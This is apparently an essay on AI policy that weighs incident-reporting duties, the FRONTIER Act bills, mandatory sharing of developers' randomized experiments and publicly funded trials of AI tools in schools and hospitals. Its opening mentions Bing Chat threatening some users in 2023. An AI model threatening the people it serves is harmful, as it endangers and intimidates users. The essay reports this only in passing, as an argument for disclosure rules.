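Companies tend to keep embarrassing information to themselves. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to Casper and colleagues. The third major bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards. The original version would have required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

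A duty to report incidents would discourage delays like the one after the Medicare breach. But it would reveal little about how common such incidents are unless companies also reported how many tasks their agents had carried out, because 20 break-ins in a million tasks would be far more worrying than 20 in a trillion.

A more ambitious law could make developers share the results of the randomized comparisons they already run. This would add little expense, because the companies have already done the experiments, and everyone could learn from the results. Independent researchers could also ask some participants for permission to check their grades or health records, so that the experiments would measure effects on users as well as their preferences. Privacy and trade secrets are legitimate concerns, so the law would have to protect personal data and let companies withhold details of how their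 models work. Companies might also run fewer experiments if they had to publish embarrassing results. All three bills focus on dangerous models, so measuring everyday benefits and harms would need separate legislation or funding.

Public funding of trials would address the free-rider problem most directly. The software study that Congress ordered cost $14.4 million, so $300 million would pay for about 20 studies of that size. The same money would fund more trials if it supported networks of schools and hospitals that agreed in advance to introduce new AI tools by lottery. Like UW Health's standing research program, such a network could start testing a new model quickly, perhaps within weeks.

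Funding would not slow the race between developers or rule out a one-in-a-million harm. It also would not make anyone act on a null result, as Dane County's experience shows. A funder could address that last problem by making it a condition of the grant that a school or hospital stop paying for a tool after a set date unless the trial has found a benefit. Germany's rule for health apps works roughly this way.
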